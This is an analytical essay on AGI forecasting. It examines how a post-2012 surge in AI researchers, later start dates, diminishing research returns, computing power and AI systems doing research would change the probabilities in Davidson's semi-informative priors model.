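Two further estimates use exponential growth from an assumed ten people working on AI in 1956 to a modern headcount. The growth rate is 13% a year with Element AI's count of authors and 17% with Tencent's much larger figure. These rates are averages over six decades, so they cannot reveal a break. Davidson preferred about 11%, based on the *AI Index Report 2019*, which found that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by 11.4% a year over two decades.

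That choice still looks reasonable, though perhaps a little high. If the number of publishing AI researchers grew by 6% to 12% a year after 2013, as the paper counts suggest, the same calculation gives a 5% to 8% chance by 2036.

### A break in 2012, worked through

Suppose first that the number of AI researchers grows by 11% a year throughout. If work accumulates continuously, the stock of researcher-years always equals 1/ln(1.11), or 9.6 years of work at the current pace. The share of that stock from the seven years between the end of 2012 and the end of 2019 is

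1 − 1.11^(−7) = 52%

More than half of all AI research ever done would then date from those seven years, even though the field's growth had not changed. Those years contain 73 trials.

Now suppose growth jumps to 30% a year at the end of 2012. By 2019 the field has three times as many researchers as it would have had on its old path. The last seven years now account for 68% of all researcher-years and contain 114 trials. Both figures have risen, but by much less than the number of researchers, for the reason shown in the table.

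| Year | Growth in researchers | Growth in total researcher-years | Trials in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 11% | 11.0% | 10.5 |
| 2013 | 30% | 11.9% | 11.3 |
| 2015 | 30% | 15.8% | 14.8 |
| 2017 | 30% | 19.6% | 18.0 |
| 2019 | 30% | 22.8% | 20.7 |

In the first year after the break, the field gains less than one additional trial, and after seven years the stock is still growing more slowly than the workforce.

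Steady growth of 17.5% a year, with no change in 2012, would produce the same 68% and 114 trials, because the number of trials between two dates depends only on how many times larger the stock has become.

The effect on the forecast depends mostly on what happens after the boom. The next table applies Davidson's central settings to four histories, all with 11% growth from 1956 to 2012. The 18% in the third row is the recent growth rate of new papers in arXiv's main machine learning category.

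| Growth in researchers after 2012 | Failed trials by 2020 | Trials from 2020 to 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11%, no break | 671 | 168 | 8% |
| 30% until 2019, then 11% again | 721 | 220 | 10% |
| 18% from then on | 689 | 253 | 11% |
| 30% from then on | 723 | 405 | 17% |

The second row shows a one-time jump that permanently triples the number of researchers but adds only two percentage points. In the long run, tripling the workforce adds 111 trials, about as many as ten and a half years of ordinary growth would.

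A permanent rise to 30% does double the forecast, but it implausibly requires the field to have more than 500 times as many researchers in 2036 as in 2012. If it had 20,000 in 2012, it would need over ten million by 2036.

The most useful thing for a forecaster to know about the deep learning transition is whether growth stayed high afterwards. The difference between 10% and 17% depends entirely on this, but it is also what the data show least clearly.

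The effect on Davidson's overall forecast is smaller still. The central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 is a weighted average, with 30% of the weight on calendar years, 30% on researcher-years, 30% on the computing power used for the largest AI systems and 10% on the possibility that AGI will never exist. A one-time jump in researchers would raise this average by roughly half a percentage point, and a permanent rise to 30% would raise it by about three points.

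Computing power affects the forecast more than the number of researchers does. Using computing power alone, Davidson reached a central estimate of 15% by 2036, because he expected falling prices and rising budgets to allow many more trials. Growth in training computation is also a better argument for changing this kind of forecast to reflect a break around 2010, since it sped up far more clearly than any count of people.

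### Moving the start date

A break could also be a reason to choose a later start date in Davidson's model. In that model, failure to build AGI before the start date is almost no evidence about the chances of success later. The usual start date is 1956, but Davidson also tries 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to that of a human brain first became affordable. The argument for 2000 is that researchers in the 1970s could not have built AGI whatever they did, so their failure should not lower estimates of researchers' chances today.

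The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036, counting each calendar year as one trial. The first two columns of results are Davidson's, and the last applies the same formula to a start in 2012.

| First-trial probability | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 | Start in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 19% | 22% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 12% | 13% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% |

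A later start date raises an optimist's forecast much more than a sceptic's. Someone who began with a chance of 1/50 a year should have become much more doubtful after 64 failures, and the later date removes most of that added doubt. Someone who began with 1/1000 had hardly changed their mind, so the later date makes almost no difference to their forecast.

The start date matters more when each researcher-year counts as a trial, because a fast-growing field accumulates failures more quickly. In Davidson's results, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the central estimate from 8% to 10% and the high estimate from 15% to 25%. A start in 2012 would give about 11% and 31%. Moving the start from 2000 to 2012 adds fairly little to the central estimate because a start in 2000 already excludes most of the failures.

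At the central settings, treating deep learning as a fresh start raises the forecast by about three percentage points, slightly more than a one-time tripling of the workforce does. The two changes need separate arguments because a surge of researchers does not by itself make earlier failures irrelevant, and a new method could do so even if the number of researchers had never changed.

Very early start dates have the opposite effect, though less than one might expect. Counting every year since 5000 BC equally would cut the central estimate to 0.22%, but Davidson points out that this gives a Bronze Age year the same weight as a year of modern research. Weighting each year by the world's population reduces those seven thousand years to 168 trials and raises the estimate to 2.9%.

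### Objections to the model

Critics of Davidson's model object most to its assumption that every trial has the same chance of success. In its simplest form, the model makes 1957 the most likely year for AGI to have arrived, which nobody believes. One reader of Epoch AI's exposition defended the assumption by pointing to Edison, who tested thousands of filament materials for the light bulb, each about as likely to work as the others. Another replied that inventors in ancient Greece could not have produced a light bulb in hundreds of years of trying, and that success became likely only once the necessary materials and theory existed. Both can be right, because the chances may be equal during the last stretch of a search but not before it, whereas Davidson's model assumes they are equal throughout.

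Davidson responds with a version of the model in which AGI requires several independent achievements. The yearly chance of success then starts very low, rises for some decades and slowly falls. If the overall chance of success in the first hundred years stays at 25%, the estimate for 2036 is 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred, compared with 4.2% in the simple model.

The results are so similar because the forecaster in this version never learns how many achievements remain. Davidson shows in an appendix that if three are known to be missing after 64 years of work on each, and each follows Laplace's rule, the chance by 2036 falls from 20% to 0.8%. Knowing how many remain can therefore change the forecast far more than any growth rate in the tables above.

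The first-trial probability affects the forecast more than a break does, and its value is close to arbitrary. With 11% growth, raising this probability from 1/1000 to 1/100 increases the chance by 2036 from 3.3% to 13%. Davidson calls all the arguments for particular values fairly weak and thinks reasonable people could differ by a factor of three or more.

Recent events have further weakened one of those arguments. The estimate that a notable conjecture had a 1/170 chance of being solved each year depended on people continuing to solve such problems at their old pace. In November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists several other major results from the same ten days. A success rate measured before such systems existed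 is therefore a poor guide to the current rate.

The model's most serious limitation is that it ignores what AI systems can do. Davidson left this out deliberately, to create a starting point that other evidence could adjust. In 2021, the omission made the near-term forecasts too high, because the systems of the time were plainly not close to AGI. Ruling out AGI before 2025 cut Davidson's central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. By late 2026, the omitted evidence favored higher forecasts instead. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months and found that most people had expected slower progress. Forecasters with the best records on geopolitical questions were among the furthest off.

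People join a field partly because it is doing well, so a surge of researchers is a sign of earlier progress as well as a cause of later work. Davidson notes that none of the trial definitions captures this. A break in growth after AlexNet might therefore have been more useful to an outside observer as evidence of earlier progress than as a measure of research input, though that evidence adds little for anyone who can look at the progress directly.

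### The contrast with forecasts from late 2026

By November 2026, prominent forecasts had moved far outside the range of these tables. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of a basic form of AGI before 2028 at over 50%. His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Both have a professional stake in the subject, but Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic.

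The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Davidson's definition of AGI is demanding too, requiring software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Yet the median date in Epoch AI's summary of Davidson's results is after 2100, at least sixty years later than Erdil's.

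No break in the number of human researchers could close this gap. With steady 11% growth, the field would have accumulated about 734 failed trials by the end of 2026. To reach a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, it would need about 2,000 more trials in one year, so the total stock of researcher-years would have to grow more than 400-million-fold. Matching Erdil's median of 2040 would require the stock to quadruple every year until then. Forecasters who expect AGI soon rely mostly on evidence about AI systems rather than on the size of the field.

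### AI systems as research labour

Research effort could still grow that fast if AI systems did the research. By late 2026 they were designing experiments, writing code and proving theorems, but counts of authors, graduates or conference attendees don't include this work.

A simple way to include AI systems that do research is to count them as the number of people it would take to do the same work. Suppose that at the end of 2026 AI doubled the effective research workforce, which then kept growing by 11% a year. The following year would contain 20 trials instead of 10.5, and the chance of AGI in that year would rise from about 0.5% to 1%. If AI multiplied the workforce by a hundred, a far larger break than any in the 2010s, the year would contain 250 trials and the chance would be about 11%.

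The difficulty is working out how much human work a given amount of AI work is equivalent to. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), one of the best attempts to measure part of this, tests how well AI models choose experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended problems typical of advanced AI research. A model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same separate AI agent wrote the code in every test, so that programming skill didn't affect the comparison. They also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

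The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing power for their experiments as the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of the model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

This factor measures how much a researcher gets out of a given amount of computing power, so it does not translate directly into researcher-years. A model with a factor of 2.3 is not equivalent to 2.3 people. The test also starts from a fixed problem, whereas human researchers first have to decide which problems are worth solving.

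As with research effort, whether AI research ability has had a recent break depends on the indicator. The best models' efficiency with computing power doubled every 14 months from 2023 until December 2025 and every three months after that. In the same tests of the same models, ability measured by final scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

On other parts of research, AI still does worse than people. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The estimate for human researchers was 77%.

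Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared the proposals with what researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but did much worse on the specific approaches. Any departure from what people did counts as a shortfall in this test, so a good idea that nobody else had would also score badly.

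An AI system may therefore do the work of several researchers at one task and less than one at another, so no single conversion from AI systems to researchers fits both. If some steps still need people, those steps limit total output however fast the others become. VentureBeat describes mathematics this way, with people still setting the agenda, supplying the initial strategies and making sense of the results. The hundredfold workforce in the example above would need AI that could take over nearly all the steps. Such AI would already be close to meeting Davidson's definition of AGI, so forecasters who included it would be assuming much of what they were trying to predict.

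Keeping to human researcher-years avoids this circularity, but it leaves out a growing part of the work. Davidson suggests a possible compromise as a topic for future research, which is to define a trial as a 1% increase in a combination of labour and computing power,

*L*^*α* · *C*^(1 − *α*)

where *C* is computing power and *α* is the weight given to human labour. Better AI researchers would then count as an increase in effective computing power, which is how Jaffe and Sherburn treat them. But someone would still have to choose *α*, and its value has probably been falling as AI takes over more of the work. A series built with a fixed *α* could then miss a real break, and one built with a changing *α* could show a break that came only from the weights.

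## Whether more researchers mean a new regime

Forecasters who count failures from 2012 instead of 1956 assume that deep learning began a new regime. A regime is a period in which one set of conditions for progress holds, so earlier periods are of little use for predicting progress within it. Calling deep learning a new regime could mean that research effort now grows faster, that researchers use a new method, or that each researcher-year yields more progress than before. Any of these could be true without the others.

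Counts of papers and people directly support only the claim about faster growth. Identifying which methods people use also requires sorting the papers by content. The counts cannot show that research yields more, because if papers are used to measure effort, results need a separate measure. Dividing papers by researchers gives only a publication rate. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites work by Kapoor and Narayanan on how far publishing and progress can diverge. Over the past century, the number of scientific publications has grown by orders of magnitude, while measures of breakthroughs have flattened.

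### The case for a new regime

A surge in effort could mark a new regime because a field with many more people and much more money may work differently. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) describes a feedback loop in deep learning. Many of deep learning's main ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s, but researchers could use them on a large scale only in the 2010s, partly thanks to graphics processors developed for video games. Once the method worked, it attracted investment, which paid for more data and computing infrastructure, and these made the method even more attractive.

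The field was also unusually good at making newcomers productive. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) attribute this to benchmarks, shared datasets such as ImageNet on which every method is scored. With a benchmark, a new doctoral student can find out whether an idea is good as soon as the program has run, whereas in most sciences colleagues can take years to decide. Extra researchers might therefore have achieved more in 2015 than they would have in 1975.

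However, Koch and Peterson date the benchmarking era from 1987 to 2011. If benchmarks changed the conditions for progress, the change came long before attendance at machine learning conferences surged, and the surge was a late result of it.

### Effort that follows success

NeurIPS attendance grew fastest after AlexNet appeared in 2012, so the surge in effort cannot have produced it. AlexNet came from a small community. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier write in *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) that neural networks lost popularity to methods that needed less computing power. A Canadian research programme brought together the groups of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and in 2006 Hinton and colleagues found an efficient way to train networks with many layers.

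Bianchini and colleagues also counted papers. They trained a language program on 197,439 arXiv abstracts and kept 30 of the terms that it found in similar contexts to "deep learning". A Web of Science search for these terms found 260,459 documents from 1990 to 2018. The three-year average growth rate was about 10% a year around 2005, fell around 2010 and then rose to about 20% by 2018. A forecaster relying on these counts around 2010 would have seen neural network research growing more slowly just before its major successes.

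They compare this pattern with the double boom of other new technologies, in which high hopes set off a first wave of work, practical difficulties end it, and a second wave begins once someone shows real benefits. In such a cycle, effort mostly follows expectations and results.

The first boom may not have been in deep learning, though. The search terms include "neural network", which also covers networks with a single hidden layer, and only 15,085 documents contain the term "deep learning". Bianchini and colleagues report that their results hold when they keep only terms that begin with "deep". But the name "deep learning" became popular only after 2006, so the narrower search can hardly confirm a boom in 2005.

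Even if researchers joined the field because of its earlier successes, faster growth in their number still brings later discoveries sooner. Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers and its next major advance requires 100,000 more researcher-years. If the number of researchers grows by 10% a year, the advance takes 7.0 years. If it grows by 30% a year, the advance takes 4.9 years. These times are the same whether the new researchers came because of AlexNet, high salaries or a government programme.

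This reply justifies an earlier date for the advance but does not establish a new regime. In the example, the advance takes the same amount of work in both cases, and the larger field finishes it sooner. A surge that depends on success may also end if the successes stop. Attendance at AI conferences fell for years after the market for expert systems collapsed in the 1980s.

### Newcomers from other fields

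Some of the people who appear to have joined machine learning still work in their own fields. Bianchini and colleagues measured the share of deep learning papers that Web of Science also classed as computer science. In the life sciences, the share fell from about 70% in 1990 to about 20% in 2018. In technology, a broad category that includes computer science, it fell from about 70% in 2005 to less than half. They conclude that biologists, physicists and engineers increasingly used deep learning as a tool for their own research, without computer scientists.

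These applications also grew the fastest. From 2017 to 2018, deep learning's share of all papers rose by 47% in the life sciences, 42% in the physical sciences and 18% in technology. Technology still had about five times as many deep learning papers as the physical sciences, so it dominates the total. But a count of deep learning papers across all sciences will increasingly reflect deep learning's use.

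Researchers who actually switched to deep learning added work to it, even though they were already researchers. For example, a computer vision specialist who began training neural networks in 2013 added a full researcher-year to deep learning every year from then on. The objection is strongest against counting people who only relabeled their work.

The effect of researchers switching to neural networks from other branches of AI also depends on which research the forecaster counts. If the forecaster assumes that only work on neural networks can lead to AGI, everyone who switched is an addition, but if the forecaster counts all AI research, as Davidson does, the switch adds no one. Even when the switch does add researchers, it is more likely to cause a one-time jump than a permanent rise in the growth rate.

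### Did deep learning displace other methods?

Klinger and colleagues examined AI papers on arXiv up to August 2020 and found that 94% of them appeared after 2012. That share doesn't prove a break, because steady growth of about 45% a year throughout arXiv's history would produce the same result. Their evidence on what the papers were about is more useful. Computer vision and language processing gained ground quickly, while topics linked to symbolic methods and, to a lesser extent, statistical techniques outside deep learning lost ground.

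These are shares of a total that was growing very fast. If a topic's share halves while the total grows tenfold, the number of papers on that topic still grows fivefold. Deep learning probably added far more work than it removed, at least on arXiv.

By most of Klinger and colleagues' measures, the diversity of topics rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017. They used a program to sort papers into topics by vocabulary, then calculated how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how much the topics differed. The result was broadly the same when they used an equal number of papers from each year, so it isn't just an effect of the growing number of papers.

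Koch and Peterson reach a gloomier conclusion from interviews, archives and their own analysis of research data. They argue that deep learning grew at the expense of other approaches and left AI with a "monoculture". The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because papers on different topics can share a method. Papers on medical scans, translation and computer security, for example, may all use the same kind of neural network.

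Some older methods were declining long before deep learning arrived. Belfiore and colleagues grouped related topics into themes for each period since 1990 and rated how developed each theme was and how closely it was linked to the rest of AI. Expert systems were declining in every period. Automated reasoning was a leading theme until 2004 and then dropped out of the results. Deep learning was a niche theme in 2010–2014 and a leading one from 2015. The ratings depend on links between topics rather than the number of papers, and the analysis found at most nine themes per period. A method could therefore drop out of the results while many people still worked on it.

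### New contents, same total

A field can change its methods completely without changing how fast it grows. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers in 2010 and grows by 10% every year. Deep learning accounts for 1% of the papers at the start, and the ratio of deep learning papers to all others doubles every year.

| Year | All papers | Deep learning | Other methods | Deep learning's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
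| 2010 | 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| 2012 | 1,210 | 47 | 1,163 | 4% |
| 2014 | 1,464 | 204 | 1,260 | 14% |
| 2016 | 1,772 | 696 | 1,076 | 39% |
| 2018 | 2,144 | 1,546 | 598 | 72% |
| 2020 | 2,594 | 2,365 | 229 | 91% |

A test for a structural break would find nothing in the total, although nine in ten papers now use a method that hardly anyone used ten years earlier. The number of deep learning papers more than doubled in the first year and was still growing by 24% a year at the end. That rate has to fall to the total's 10% as deep learning's share approaches 100%. A change of method therefore produces rapid growth and then a slowdown in the count of papers using the new method, even when the number of researchers follows its old trend.

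Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, find a similar steadiness in real data. They estimate that the yearly number of AI papers has long grown at a roughly constant 7.2% a year, doubling about every ten years. Patents followed the same trend overall but have grown much faster since 2012. The growth in papers looks steady partly because the series has only one figure per decade before 2000, which would hide a slowdown of a few years.

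### Do added researchers contribute less?

A field that grows quickly may get less from each new person, because the most talented people may have joined already and a crowded field duplicates more work. *Position* (2024), which argues for publishing failed experiments, contends that the large number of people in machine learning has made the field inefficient. Researchers rarely publish ideas that did not work, so others spend time on the same failures. The paper does not estimate how much effort this wastes.

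The work may also become harder for everyone. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that researchers can make some improvements only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data. According to *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?*, an analysis of AI papers, researchers have to learn more than before to contribute something new.

A surge in researchers speeds up discovery even when returns diminish. Economists often assume that the output of ideas depends on *S*^*λ*, where *S* is the number of researchers and *λ* is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. If *λ* is 0.75, tripling the number of researchers multiplies the output of ideas by 3^0.75, or about 2.3, although the average researcher contributes about a quarter less.

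#### Evidence from computer chips

The best-known evidence on diminishing returns comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers who work on it:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

They measure effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. If a growing field has to hire less talented people, it pays them less, so they add less to the measured effort. Counts of authors or conference attendees don't adjust for this difference in talent.

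Computer chips are the clearest example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, while the research effort behind this growth rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The size of the fall depends on which companies' spending counts as chip research, but even the most cautious estimate is a factor of eight. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

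*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* notes that other economists dispute this conclusion, partly because they consider the measurements flawed. Chip researchers, for example, also work on goals other than fitting more transistors on a chip. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, accepts this point but doubts that it can explain such a large fall in measured research productivity. If productivity had stayed constant, the share of chip research devoted to density would have had to fall from 100% in 1970 to about 5%.

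#### Besiroglu's estimate for machine learning

Besiroglu's 2020 master's thesis applied the same approach to machine learning. According to Clancy, Besiroglu measured effort by the number of different authors who published on a subject in Web of Science and arXiv, and progress by benchmark results, including 56 measures for computer vision. The number of authors in computer vision rose about tenfold but progress did not speed up, so progress per researcher must have fallen by about 90%. The results were similar for language processing and for machine learning on graphs, which are networks of linked items.

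This is the most direct evidence against the claim that each researcher-year yields more under deep learning, but the 90% fall is probably an overestimate. Wider use of arXiv probably inflated the growth in authors. Some of the new authors were also not trying to raise benchmark scores. Klinger and colleagues, for instance, found growing interest in security, privacy and ethics. Neither problem alone is likely to explain a tenfold rise.

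A surge in researchers can also cause the fall in productivity that critics cite against it. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity in chip research may have dropped so quickly because effort rose so fast, which used up the easier ideas sooner. If the same happened in machine learning, Besiroglu's result would be a consequence of rapid growth in the number of researchers, and slower growth would have left more of the easy ideas for later.

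### If the number of researchers kept to its old trend

If machine learning resembles chip research, the number of researchers has to grow by about 7% a year to keep progress at a constant rate. With no growth, the rate of progress would halve in about ten years. In Muehlhauser and Sinick's data, the number of AI papers grew by 8.4% a year from 1995 to 2010. If the number of researchers grew about as fast, continuing that trend would have roughly maintained the old pace of progress but not increased it by much. So if progress accelerated after 2012 and the growth of the workforce did not, most of the acceleration must have come from something else.

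A related measure is the returns to research. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), these equal the growth rate of a technology's efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort when both rates are steady. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) puts the returns at about 0.8 for computer chess, which has the best data. For computer vision, it gives a 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4. The table shows the long-run growth in efficiency that these values imply.

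| Growth in effort per year | Returns of 0.8 | Returns of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 26% |
| 30% | 23% | 88% |

Steady effort gives steady progress in every case. But effort that grows by 10% a year with high returns produces slightly faster progress than effort that grows by 30% a year with low returns. Not knowing the returns in computer vision therefore matters about as much as not knowing whether the growth of effort tripled. *Estimating Idea Production* warns that such estimates are tentative, and that simply dividing one growth rate by the other probably gives much too high a figure for chess.

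Computing power is the most likely source of any additional progress. Growth in the computation used for training changed pace around 2010 much more clearly than any count of people did. Koch and Peterson argue that deep learning took over because it benefited uniquely from large datasets and better computers, not because of a major intellectual advance.

Douglas and Verstyuk combine people and computers in a single formula,

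*Y* = *A* · *K*^0.2 · *L*^0.8

where *Y* is the output of AI research, *K* is computing power, *L* is the number of people in relevant jobs and *A* is a constant. They took the weights from the way US research organisations divide their income between staff and equipment. Computing power that doubles every two years then adds one doubling of output every ten years, and additional researchers contribute the rest. Their index of benchmark results doubled much faster than that, every 2.5 to 3 years. When they allowed for faster growth in computing power after 2010, the formula fitted the index better, with no change in the trend for people. It did not fit the number of papers better. The weight of 0.2 is probably too low for companies that train large AI systems, because they spend far more on computers than a typical laboratory does.

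Some economists count computing power as part of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* averages the growth rates of the number of researchers and of computing power, weighting each by its share of spending. If spending is split equally, and the number of researchers grows by 10% a year while computing power doubles every year, effort grows by 55% a year. Research effort measured this way could break sharply from its trend even if the number of researchers kept growing steadily.

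It is difficult to tell whether researchers became more productive or just had better computers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that existing estimates of the returns to AI research come from years when computing power also grew rapidly, so they may credit researchers with gains that depended on hardware. The Transformer, for example, brings large improvements when developers train it with a lot of computing power, but fairly small ones when they use little.
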